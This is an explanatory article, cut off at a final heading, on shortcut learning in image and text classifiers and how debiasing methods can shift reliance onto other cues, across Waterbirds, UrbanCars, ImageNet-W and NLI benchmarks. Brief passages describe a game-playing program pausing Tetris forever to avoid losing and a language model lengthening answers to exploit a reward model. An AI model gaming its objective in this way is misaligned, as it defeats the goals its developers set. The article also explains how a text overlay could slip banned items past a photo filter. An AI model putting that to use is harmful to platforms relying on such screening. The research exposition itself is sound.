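# Bias reduction in learned classifiers and the shortcuts it leaves behind

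## What shortcuts are and how bias reduction works

A learned classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into species or online comments into toxic and harmless. Developers gather examples, people label each one with the correct category, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimization (ERM, or ordinary training), minimizes the average error over all the examples. Bias reduction, or debiasing, is any change to the data, training, internal representation or output meant to weaken the classifier's reliance on a cue it should not use.

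A classifier learns such cues because training minimises its average error, which does not depend on how it reaches its answers. Suppose nearly every photograph labelled "cow" shows a cow on grass. A rule that detects grass then gets nearly every cow right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses this example: image networks that did well on ordinary cow pictures failed on cows at the beach, and a network could label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Grass here is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task and can fail elsewhere. The look of the animal is the *core feature*, the property the classifier is supposed to use. Which cue is the core feature depends on the task. In the bird example from the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024),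 someone who wanted to sort birds by habitat would treat the background as the core feature and the bird as the distraction.

Ordinary tests do not expose the problem, because developers usually draw the test pictures from the same collection as the training pictures, so the cows in them also stand on grass. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example with stars and moons. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners, so position separated the classes, as did shape and size. A simple network learned to classify by position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than random guessing once the shapes moved.

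Classifiers use position rather than shape mostly because position is easier to learn. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit in 99% of the pictures. A network trained to identify the digit scored 50.3% on test pictures where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. A network trained to identify the colour, with the digit as the misleading cue, scored 99.97%. The correlation was the same both times, but it hurt accuracy only when the misleading cue was the easier one to learn. This is only a tendency. The *Navigating Shortcuts* survey cites cases where models rely on shortcuts that are no easier to learn, for instance because the core feature is the noisier signal.

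Waterbirds is the standard laboratory version of the cow problem. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it by pasting photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 show a waterbird on land and 184 a landbird on water, so a classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of them. Average accuracy is therefore nearly useless here, and researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy over the four combinations of bird and background. Ordinary training gave 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

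A network with a low score of this kind may still have learned to recognise birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and got 73.8% on the worst group. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%. It had learned the core feature almost as well as a network that never saw a misleading background, but on the original images the background outweighed that feature in its predictions.

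Newer multimodal language models still show accuracy gaps linked to background cues, but not consistently. *SpurLens* (2025) reports that the gap for Qwen 3.5 is 14.7 points for black grouse and grass but zero for great white sharks and alligators. These gaps may have other causes too. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that a similar gap, for animals in unusual settings, remained after the background was removed, so the background cannot fully explain that gap.

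### Two meanings of bias

So far "bias" has meant reliance on an irrelevant cue. The word also means unequal treatment of groups of people, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave that second meaning an exact form, *equalized odds*. Write $Y$ for the true outcome, $\hat Y$ for the prediction and $A$ for the group a person belongs to. The condition is

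$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y), \qquad y \in \{0, 1\}.$$

For a lender, this means approving each group at the same rate among people who would repay, and likewise among people who would default. The condition does not depend on which features the predictor used. Hardt and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can distinguish between certain predictors whose internal dependencies differ, even when people would judge one fairer than another.

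The two meanings overlap when the irrelevant cue indicates group membership. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) describes training data for toxic-comment filters in which mentions of certain races or religions are correlated with toxicity. A filter trained on this data treats those mentions as evidence of toxicity and does worst on harmless comments about those groups. In other cases, only one meaning applies. The grass shortcut isn't unfair to anyone, and a face recognizer may do badly on a minority because its training data included few of their faces, even if there is no misleading cue to remove.

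Deleting the group attribute from the data tends not to remove bias, because other features encode the same information. Amazon's experimental hiring tool, trained on past decisions, favored men. Geirhos and colleagues note that removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges.

### The families of method

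*Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) sorts debiasing methods by whether they act before, during or after training. Sorting them by what they change is more useful here.

One way to reduce bias is to change the training data. A developer can mask the part of the picture that holds the cue or synthesize pictures that break the correlation, both of which *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists as options. A developer can also rebalance the data by discarding examples from the large groups or giving more weight to those from the small groups. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites evidence that in very large networks, discarding examples works where adding weight fails.

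**The weight of each group.** GroupDRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, needs a group label on every training example. In place of the average loss it minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst,

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $n_g$ for the size of group $g$ and $\ell$ for the loss on one example. JTT ("just train twice") avoids most of the labelling. It trains a first model briefly, collects the examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model with those examples repeated many times. On four datasets Liu and colleagues closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and GroupDRO this way, but they still needed a small set with group labels to tune the method. Deep feature reweighting, or DFR, comes from Kirichenko and colleagues and follows from their grey-background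 result: if the network already contains the core feature, it is enough to retrain the last layer on a small set in which all groups are equally large. The smallest group limits the size of that set, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out. Drawn from the Waterbirds training pictures, it would hold 4 × 56 = 224 of them.

Nam and colleagues train two networks side by side, a main network and a deliberately biased helper whose loss function exaggerates whatever is easy to learn. The main network gives each example the weight $L_B/(L_B + L_D)$, where $L_B$ is the helper's loss on that example and $L_D$ is the main network's. Examples the helper does badly on therefore count most. When colour matched the digit in 99.5% of training pictures, the method raised accuracy on unbiased digits from 35.3% to 63.4%. It assumes that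 the shortcut is easier to learn than the task, so the helper would miss a shortcut that is about as hard to learn.

The network represents each input internally as a vector, a long list of numbers. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change to these vectors that makes their average the same for every value of an attribute. It also proves that linear classifiers are unable to detect the attribute exactly when these averages are equal. Nonlinear classifiers may still detect it.

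Some methods leave the trained model unchanged and adjust only its output. Hardt and colleagues set a separate decision threshold for each group, sometimes with some randomness, so that the groups' error rates match. The same idea works on reward models, which are trained on preferences between responses and whose scores are used to train a language model or select its answers. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects these scores for answer length and improves nearly all of the 33 models in its main test. However, a correction this late can use only the score and the group, and *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) shows that the result can be far from the best available.

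### What can happen after a repair

Bias reduction is meant to produce *real improvement*, in which the classifier relies less on the targeted shortcut and more on the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues report what looks like real improvement on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, gender is the shortcut, and blond men are scarce (1,387 of 162,770 training pictures). With a strong penalty on large parameters, accuracy on the worst group was 37.8% with ordinary training and 86.7% with GroupDRO, while average accuracy fell from 95.8% with ordinary training to 93.5% with GroupDRO.

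With only the usual weak penalty the two methods tied at 41.1%, which is *no effect* at all. A large network can fit every training picture. Every group's training loss is then close to zero already, and an objective that concentrates on the worst group has almost nothing left to reduce. (On Waterbirds GroupDRO did gain in that setting, from 60.0% to 76.9%, so the failure is not automatic.)

The 86.7% looks like real improvement only because the groups used to measure it are defined by hair colour and gender alone. A network that had switched from relying on gender to relying on studio lighting could get the same score, provided lighting was also correlated with hair colour in the test pictures. That would be *bias substitution*, in which bias reduction shifts the network's reliance from the targeted shortcut to another. The *Navigating Shortcuts* survey warns that the usual evaluations can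 miss this, and one of the works it cites in support had already measured the effect in UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with two planted shortcuts.

*Overcorrection* can reverse a bias. Waterbirds has 3,498 landbirds on land and 56 waterbirds on land. If reweighting counts each of those 56 more than 62 times, a land background goes with waterbirds more often than with landbirds in the reweighted data. A classifier trained on that data has a new shortcut, which is to predict "waterbird" from a land background.

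Overcorrection can also destroy useful information, and for direction removal there is a proof that some loss is unavoidable. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, study chest X-rays in which the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide is a chest tube, a common treatment for it. The core of the argument fits in a few lines. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average vectors of patients with and without the condition, and suppose the tube leaves no trace in the averages once the diagnosis is fixed. If a share $\pi_1$ of the patients with a tube have the condition, their average vector is $m_0 + \pi_1(m_1 - m_0)$, and for patients without a tube it is $m_0 + \pi_0(m_1 - m_0)$. Erasing the tube across the whole population makes these two averages equal, so

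$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(m_1 - m_0) = 0.$$

Tube and diagnosis are associated, so $\pi_1 \neq \pi_0$. Therefore $m_1 = m_0$, and the averages no longer distinguish the diagnoses. Keeping the diagnosis signal requires either leaving the tube readable among patients with the same diagnosis or not erasing it across the population. In He and colleagues' experiments with LEACE, that signal was weaker and the tube was still detectable within each diagnosis.

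A shortcut found in a repaired classifier may have been there before the repair. Suppose the cow classifier also responds to fences, and painting out the fence lowers its accuracy by 6 points before anyone treats the grass problem. If painting it out still lowers accuracy by 6 points after the repair, the fence is a *residual shortcut*, one that the repair neither created nor made worse. If accuracy now falls by 15 points, the classifier relies on the fence more than it did. Testing only the repaired classifier would flag the fence in both cases, so telling them apart requires making the same edit to the same pictures and testing the classifier before and after the repair. Reliance on the fence can grow even if its weight stays the same. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's scores on Waterbirds are roughly the sum of a contribution from the bird and one from the background. If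 the cow classifier's scores add up like this, weakening the grass's contribution can let the fence determine predictions in pictures where the grass used to outweigh it.

### Adversaries and rare weaknesses

How much a leftover shortcut matters depends on where the inputs come from. An adversary is anything that selects inputs for the score they receive, such as a person who rewords an abusive comment until the filter passes it. Geirhos and colleagues treat adversarial examples, tiny changes to an input that overturn the prediction, as worst-case tests of the same weakness that makes classifiers miss cows on beaches. A person with access to the training data can also plant a shortcut, such as a small coloured patch that always appears with one label.

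An adversary may also be an optimization process without intentions. One program built to play Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. Training a language model to score well with a reward model strengthens whatever raises the score. If longer answers score higher, the model's answers get longer, even if they don't get better.

A weakness that affects few examples barely lowers average accuracy on ordinary data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training pictures, so a classifier that gets 40% of them wrong loses less than half a percentage point of average accuracy. But someone who submits only pictures of waterbirds on land will get wrong answers 40% of the time. A repair that moves a weakness from a common cue to a rare one can therefore raise average accuracy and still leave that person as able to cause errors as before.

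Search has the same effect even when no one knows where the weakness is. If one answer in a thousand triggers a flaw that inflates its score, a single random answer will almost never do so. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent answers does is $1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$, which is 63% for a thousand answers and over 99% for five thousand. A procedure that keeps the highest-scoring answer will then tend to keep one that triggers the flaw. Training finds such flaws faster than blind sampling because each step makes high-scoring answers more likely in the next round.

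## Image classifiers: backgrounds, nearby objects and watermarks

Waterbirds contains one planted shortcut, so it cannot be used to test whether a repair makes a classifier rely more on a second. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts and makes that test possible. Weakening one shortcut often made the other more harmful. Later papers named this problem after the title, which refers to the arcade game in which hitting one mole brings up another.

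Every UrbanCars picture shows a car in the middle, a scene behind it and a smaller object to its right. The task is to separate urban cars (such as sedans and hatchbacks) from country cars (trucks, vans and SUVs). The backgrounds are also either urban (such as alleys and crosswalks) or country (such as forest and field roads), as are the objects (urban ones such as fire hydrants and stop signs, country ones such as cows, horses and sheep). In the training data, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, and the two cues are independent for a given type of car. Of the 8,000 training pictures, about 7,220 therefore have both cues matching the car, 380 have only the background mismatched, 380 have only the object mismatched, and 20 have both mismatched. The test pictures are divided equally among the eight combinations of car, background and object type.

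Worst-group accuracy would mostly record what happens when both cues are wrong, so Li and colleagues added three measures. They start from an average accuracy $A$ that weights each group by its share of the training data. Let $A_b$ be the accuracy on pictures where only the background is wrong, $A_o$ the accuracy where only the object is wrong, and $A_{bo}$ the accuracy where both are. Then

$$\text{background gap} = A - A_b, \qquad \text{object gap} = A - A_o, \qquad \text{joint gap} = A - A_{bo}.$$

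Each of these three sets of pictures is a *flip group*, meaning that specified shortcuts point to the wrong label and all the others point to the right one.

With ordinary training, a standard ResNet-50 averaged 97.6% accuracy. Its background gap was 15.3 points, its object gap 11.2 and its joint gap 69.2, far more than the other two combined. When one cue is wrong, the network can usually still classify the car correctly from the car itself and the other cue. When both are wrong, they tend to affect the prediction more than the car does, and accuracy drops to 28.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

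### Labels for one cue only

Developers can label only the shortcuts they know about. Li and colleagues simulated this by giving several methods the labels for one cue and withholding those for the other, both during training and when choosing which version of the network to keep. The table gives some of their results in percentage points, averaged over six runs. Balanced subsampling discards pictures until all labelled groups are the same size. A negative gap means accuracy on the flip group was above the average.

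| Method | Cues with labels | Average accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO | background | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Balanced subsampling | background | 92.6 | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| DFR | background | 97.4 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| GroupDRO | object | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Balanced subsampling | object | 93.1 | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
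| DFR | object | 97.4 | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| GroupDRO | both | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Balanced subsampling | both | 71.1 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| DFR | both | 89.7 | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

With background labels, GroupDRO cut the background gap from about 15 points to 4, but the nearby-object gap grew from 11 to 27. Balanced subsampling with nearby-object labels widened the background gap from 15 to 60. The resulting classifier got 33% of pictures right when only the background was mismatched and 31% when the nearby object was mismatched too, so the nearby object had almost no effect and the classifier was relying on the background nearly all the time.

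The training data help explain this outcome. About 200 training pictures show an urban car on a country background, and GroupDRO with background labels gives these pictures extra weight when the network does badly on them. But about 190 of them also have an urban object beside the car, so a network can do well on this group by using the object, and the training objective does not penalize this.

The joint gap usually shrank even as the gap for the hidden cue grew. GroupDRO with background labels brought it down from about 69 points to 56.5, because only one of the two misleading cues still had much influence. So a developer who checked only the worst of the eight groups would probably have seen progress. Meanwhile accuracy on pictures with only the object wrong had dropped from about 86% to 69%, and those pictures are 19 times as common in the training data as pictures with both cues wrong.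 (As with the fences in the cow example, the gap can widen even if the network gives objects no more weight than before.)

Labels for both cues reduced reliance on both, but average accuracy fell to 91.6% for GroupDRO and 71.1% for balanced subsampling. The subsampling result isn't surprising, since the smallest of the eight groups has about 10 training pictures, and cutting every group to that size leaves about 80 of the 8,000. With labels for only one cue, there are four groups and about 800 pictures remain.

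DFR is a more cautious method that retrains only the last layer. In this experiment it used the same balanced sample as the subsampling method, which retrains the full network, so the two differ only in how much they retrain. With background labels, DFR left an object gap of 13.6 points, compared with 36.4 for full retraining. But with labels for both cues, its joint gap was 45.2 points and full retraining's was 6.3. A developer who suspects that there are unlabelled cues might reasonably prefer DFR, even though it is less effective when both cues are labelled.

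A training technique can shift a classifier's reliance between cues even when it isn't meant to reduce bias. CutMix, which developers use to raise ordinary accuracy, pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. On UrbanCars it reduced the object gap to 4.8 points but tripled the background gap to 45, and accuracy when both cues were wrong fell to about 10%. Li and colleagues suspect that mixing labels by area is the cause, because the background fills more of the picture than the car does. CutMix also lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.9% to 47.4%.

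### Inferring the shortcut from an early model

Methods such as JTT avoid the need for cue labels by training a model briefly and assuming that the pictures it gets wrong are the ones that go against the shortcut. With two shortcuts, the gaps depend on how long this first model trains. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), JTT reduced the background gap to 8.1 points and raised the object gap to 13.3. After two epochs, the background gap rose to 23.3 and the object gap fell to 5.3. EIIL, which infers groups from an early model and passes them to GroupDRO, showed the same reversal, with the background gap rising from 4.2 to 21.5 and the object gap falling from 24.7 to 6.8.

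To find the reason, Li and colleagues examined the ordinary network's early training, comparing its urban-or-country answers on balanced pictures with the true label of each cue. After the first epoch, the answers matched the background 82.6% of the time, the object 60.6% and the car itself 55.2%. A model like that fails mostly on pictures with the wrong background, so JTT repeats those pictures and the second model learns to rely less on backgrounds. But in most of the repeated pictures, the object still matches the car. By the second epoch, the match with the background had fallen to about 71% and the match with the object had risen to about the same level.

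This explains the first-epoch results well, but the second-epoch results less well. A model that relies equally on both cues should make mistakes that expose both, yet in the second case JTT corrected only the reliance on the object. Still, the practical difficulty is that the network learns the cues at different times, and no single early model gives a clean list of the pictures that contradict each one.

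Two obvious remedies did not shrink the gaps. Training the first model for 40 to 60 epochs, the range that suits Waterbirds, left them about as large as ordinary training did. Nam and colleagues' method uses one deliberately biased helper network, so Li and colleagues added a second, hoping each would learn a different cue. The gaps were then 15.6 and 12.7 points, slightly larger than with no bias reduction.

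*Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most extreme result for the single-helper method, on a different dataset. The pictures are handwritten digits with one colour on the left and another on the right, and each colour was correlated with the digit in training. When only the left colour was misleading at test time, the method raised accuracy from 79.5% to 98.6%. When only the right colour was misleading, it lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 4.7%, a failure that a test of the left colour alone would have missed.

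### The carton watermark

One objection to the UrbanCars experiment is that both cues are artificial, pasted into the images. Li and colleagues therefore looked for shortcuts in ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes long used to train and compare image classifiers. They found one in the "carton" class, where many training pictures have a Chinese watermark across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or of someone to contact there. The carton pictures in the validation set have no such watermark, and ResNet-50 scored 48% on them, compared with 76% over all classes.

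ImageNet-W measures how much classifiers rely on watermarks. It is a copy of the ImageNet validation set with a half-transparent line of Chinese characters laid over every picture. Adding the watermark is a *label-preserving edit*, a change that alters a suspected shortcut but not the correct label. It lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on real cartons by 40 points. The average probability that the network assigned to "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%, and its answer for pictures of hens, ostriches and tiger sharks changed to "carton".

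The shortcut probably doesn't account for all of the 26.7 points, since text across the middle of a picture also hides part of the subject. The drop also varied widely with the text, from 2.7 to 26.6 points across seven strings, and was largest for dense Chinese characters that resemble the original watermarks. But every string raised accuracy on cartons, which is hard to explain by obstruction.

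Methods designed to reduce reliance on texture or background did not remove reliance on the watermark. Style transfer repaints training pictures in random artistic styles so that texture no longer predicts the class, but the outlines of the watermark's characters survive and sometimes stand out more. Background replacement also keeps the watermark, because it lies over the object that is cut out and pasted onto a new background. When Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of ResNet-50, the watermark raised accuracy on the carton class by 30 points after ordinary training and by 36 after either method.

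That comparison is weaker than it looks because ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the difference between 30 and 36 points is three pictures. When a ResNet-50 was trained entirely on restyled pictures, the watermark raised its carton accuracy by 52 points instead of 40, but its accuracy over all classes dropped by 17.3 points instead of 26.7, and its average probability of "carton" rose by less. Style training seems to have made the network more likely to recognise a carton by its watermark, but less likely to mistake other things for cartons because of one. Li and colleagues count any increase over ordinary training as amplification, and several of their ImageNet increases are only a few tenths of a point, so the UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence.

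More training data did not eliminate these shortcuts either. SWAG, a network pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, lost 20 points on drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects, compared with 50 for an ordinary network of the same design. When developers adapted SWAG to ImageNet by training only a final layer, its background gap was 10.4 points, about twice the ordinary network's 5.4. Adjusting the whole network reduced the gap to 4.4. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and had no training on ImageNet labels, still scored 12 to 16 points higher on cartons when the watermark was present. One large web collection used to train versions of CLIP also contains pictures of watermarked cartons.

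Anyone who can put text on a picture can exploit the watermark shortcut. The attack needs no access to the network's parameters and no separate calculation for each image, because one fixed string works across the whole collection. If a marketplace screened sellers' photographs with a classifier that had this shortcut, a seller could add a faint line of characters and have a fair chance of getting a banned item past the filter. Trying several strings would improve the odds, since the wording matters so much. Training on restyled pictures shrank the network's accuracy gap between ordinary and restyled images from 69 points to 4, but the overlay still lowered its accuracy by 17 points. A developer who fixed the texture bias and then tested only for texture would miss this remaining weakness.

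The attack pushes predictions towards only one class, and it worked far better on ResNet-50 than on larger models. The most resistant network in the main comparison lost 3.1 points, and CLIP's average probability of "carton" hardly changed.

Overlaying random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters on training pictures of every class targeted the watermark shortcut directly. It reduced the watermark drop from 25.4 points to 5.8 and barely changed the texture and background gaps. Deleting the watermarked pictures would be harder, because a developer would first have to detect them, and the detector might have shortcuts of its own. Deletion could also make the classifier worse on pictures from China, because many of the watermarked pictures come from Chinese shopping sites.

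### Repairs that cover several cues

Li and colleagues proposed Last Layer Ensemble as their own answer. It starts with one edit for each known shortcut: on UrbanCars, swapping in a background or an object from the other class. Training on all the edits together can work badly because one edit may strengthen a cue that another is meant to weaken, as style transfer can with watermarks. So the method keeps one shared network and gives it several last layers, one for each kind of edited picture and one for unedited pictures. A further small classifier estimates which kind of picture it is looking at. If $s_d(x)$ is the vector of class scores from the last layer for kind $d$, the final scores are

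$$s(x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\, s_d(x).$$

On UrbanCars, this left gaps of 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with an average accuracy of 96.7%. On ImageNet, it cut the watermark drop from 25.4 points to 6.2 and also reduced the texture and background gaps. A single last layer trained on all the edits nearly matched this on the watermark drop but had a larger background gap. On texture, the single layer did worse with restyled pictures and slightly better with drawings and other artistic versions.

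Last Layer Ensemble needs no cue labels on individual pictures, but it needs a list of the shortcuts and a working edit for each. On UrbanCars, the edits relied on exact masks of the car and the object. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may amplify a shortcut missing from the list. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) shows that a small learned detector can replace the exact masks. On a synthetic set of four vehicle types in four settings, this approach matched the overall accuracy of a method that used exact masks. It handles only backgrounds, so other cues would still need their own edits.

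Kim and colleagues use labels instead of edits. They group the training pictures by which biases agree with the label and which conflict with it, so two biases give four groups, each containing every class. Relying on a shortcut lowers the loss in groups where it agrees and raises it where it conflicts. The method looks for parameters at which no small change would help every group at once. Let $L_g$ be the loss on group $g$ and $w_g$ its weight, with all weights positive and adding up to 1. The network minimizes $\sum_g w_g L_g(\theta)$, and the method adjusts the weights at intervals to reduce

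$$\sum_g w_g L_g(\theta) + \lambda \Big\lVert \sum_g w_g \nabla_\theta L_g(\theta) \Big\rVert^2 .$$

The second term is zero when the weighted gradients of the groups cancel. The first has the side effect of giving more weight to groups whose training loss is already low. This is useful with data this skewed, because the rarest group, where every bias conflicts, is so small that the network memorizes it and drives its training loss down. GroupDRO would tend to give little weight to such a group.

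Kim and colleagues made MultiCelebA from the CelebA faces to test the new method on real photographs. The task is to recognise high cheekbones, and the training set is skewed so that gender and age each agree with the label 95.3% of the time. On faces where both conflicted with the label, ordinary training scored 19.0%, GroupDRO 74.6% and the new method 82.6%. But average accuracy on the training mix fell from 97.0% to 84.3%. On UrbanCars, the new method had a joint gap of 4.2 points.

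Kim and colleagues also tested the method with a third bias that was not labelled in training, whether the mouth is slightly open. On faces where all three biases conflicted with the label, the method scored 70.0%, against 11.1% for ordinary training. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out bias substitution. The damage in UrbanCars appeared on pictures where only the hidden cue was wrong, and the published results give no separate figure for faces where only the mouth conflicts. The method also requires a label for every targeted bias on every training picture, which they defend as a first step, with automatic labelling to follow.

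Generalized Multi-Bias Mitigation, from *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025), also needs bias labels during training but not afterwards. It first trains a separate encoder to recognise each known bias and adds the encoders' output vectors to the main network's internal vector, so that the classifier has explicit information about the biases as it learns. It then fine-tunes the main network without those additions, using a penalty that discourages the loss from depending on the part of each bias vector that is perpendicular to the image's own vector. This penalty is too weak to support the paper's claim of provable invariance, because it has a weight of 0.01 and shrinks further on images that the network already classifies with confidence, where the gradient of the loss is close to zero.

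The accuracy gains are still substantial. On digits whose foreground and background colours matched the label 99% of the time, accuracy on unbiased test pictures rose from 25.5% to 74.6%. The results on CelebA, where the task was to identify gender and the biases were lipstick and heavy make-up, are harder to interpret. Dwivedi and colleagues measured how far each model's predictions exaggerated the link between gender and make-up in the test pictures. Ordinary training scored 0.37 and their method 0.35, almost the same. BAdd, an earlier debiasing method, scored 1.39, even though it was more accurate than ordinary training on faces that went against the bias. Dwivedi and colleagues did not test UrbanCars or withhold a labelled cue, so their results don't show how the method affects a shortcut that nobody has identified.

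*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reran the UrbanCars benchmark with newer methods included. Ordinary training gave gaps of 8.3 points for background, 10.1 for the co-occurring object and 61.4 for both together. JTT cut the background gap to 1.2 points but widened the object gap to 16.4. The object figure varied a good deal across the three runs (standard deviation 4.7), but it agrees with what Li and colleagues found when they stopped JTT's first model after one epoch.

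In the same runs, JTT's joint gap shrank to 16.5 points. Accuracy rose from 37% to 76% on pictures with both cues wrong, but fell from 88% to 76% on pictures with only the object wrong. Whether this is an improvement depends on the pictures the classifier will be used on. If they resemble the training data, pictures with only the object wrong are 19 times as common as those with both cues wrong, so JTT loses more than it gains. Raising the lowest accuracy matters more if an adversary picks the pictures.

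Alavi closed all three gaps by randomizing both cues in every training picture. The background gap was 0.5 points and the object gap 2.1, accuracy with both cues wrong was slightly above average, and worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0% to 94.1%. This method needs no cue labels, but it needs exact edits of both cues, which are possible because UrbanCars pictures are assembled from separate parts. When image-generation software made the edits instead, worst-group accuracy averaged 72.0% over three runs, ranging from 64.8% to 76.8%. The software rarely damaged the car, and when an edit failed, it usually left the shortcut unchanged.

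ShortcutProbe, one of the methods in the rerun, used neither cue labels nor edits. It searches a trained network's internal vectors for directions that carry shortcuts and retrains the last layer to depend on them less. Its gaps were all close to 3 points, and its worst-group accuracy was 88.5%. It uses only the class labels of held-out pictures, but in UrbanCars those pictures are balanced so that neither cue predicts the label. A developer whose held-out pictures came from the same skewed source as the training data would not have that advantage.

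## Sentence-pair classifiers with one known and one hidden cue

Text classifiers can also swap one shortcut for another. The closest counterpart to UrbanCars comes from tasks that compare two sentences. In *natural language inference*, a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be too), contradicts it, or does neither.

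The two standard training collections, SNLI and MNLI, contain shortcuts because the crowd workers who wrote them fell into habits. Workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and they tended to use words like "no" or "not" in contradictions. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that a simple classifier given only the hypothesis could label about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MNLI correctly, compared with about a third for random guessing.

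Another shortcut is to predict entailment whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. This fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs with full word overlap that are entailments and only 261 that are not. They built a test set called HANS from 30,000 full-overlap pairs, half of them non-entailments. Four models trained on MNLI got nearly all the entailments right, but mostly scored below 10% on the non-entailments, where guessing would give 50%. Even the 261 counterexamples are weak evidence against the shortcut, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model can fit those by learning a second shortcut based on negation.

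### Six tasks with planted cues

Nobody knows how many shortcuts SNLI and MNLI contain, so it is hard to tell what a classifier relies on instead after bias reduction. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, therefore built six two-class tasks with two planted cues each. Three tasks use pairs of ten-number lists. Depending on the task, the classifier must determine whether the first list starts with the larger number, whether its first five numbers have the larger sum, or (the "factorization" task) whether the first five numbers of either list add up to a multiple of 7, 11 or 13. The other three use English sentences and require the classifier to tell synonyms from antonyms, reason with "and" and "or", or use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.

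The known cue is a single token. In the number tasks, a 1 in the lists goes with one class and a 2 with the other. The hidden cue is an overlap between the two inputs. The last numbers match in one class, and the second-to-last numbers match in the other. The two cues are independent of each other and of the real task, and some pairs contain neither. Ravichander and colleagues trained the language model BERT on these tasks and applied bias reduction only to the token cue.

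All three methods they tested use a biased helper that predicts the label from the known cue alone. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the helper gives to the correct label of example $i$, set to 0.5 when the cue is absent. *Example reweighting* multiplies each example's ordinary loss $\ell_i$ by a weight that shrinks as the helper becomes more confident in the right answer:

$$L = \sum_i \frac{1-p_i}{\sum_j (1-p_j)}\, \ell_i .$$

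*Product of experts* multiplies the helper's probabilities by the main model's and trains the main model on the combined prediction. If the main model gives the correct label probability $q_i$, the loss for two classes is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{p_i q_i}{p_i q_i + (1-p_i)(1-q_i)} .$$

After training, the developer discards the helper and uses only the main model.

Suppose the helper gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 and the main model is undecided, at 0.5. Reweighting gives this example a weight of 0.05 before normalization, compared with 0.5 for an example without the cue. In product of experts, the combined probability is 0.95, so the gradient on the main model's score is 0.05 instead of 0.5. Either way, the cue reduces the example's training signal to a tenth. If the cue points to the wrong label, $p_i$ is 0.05 and the signal is 0.95, which is 19 times as strong as when the cue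 is right. As in UrbanCars, the hidden cue still predicts the label in the examples that keep their weight, so the main model can learn from it.

*Confidence regularization* trains a second model to copy the predictions of a model trained in the ordinary way. The method first moves those predictions towards 50–50 wherever the helper is confident in the right answer. This discourages the second model from being very confident when the cue reveals the answer, but those examples keep their full weight in training.

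### Where the reliance went

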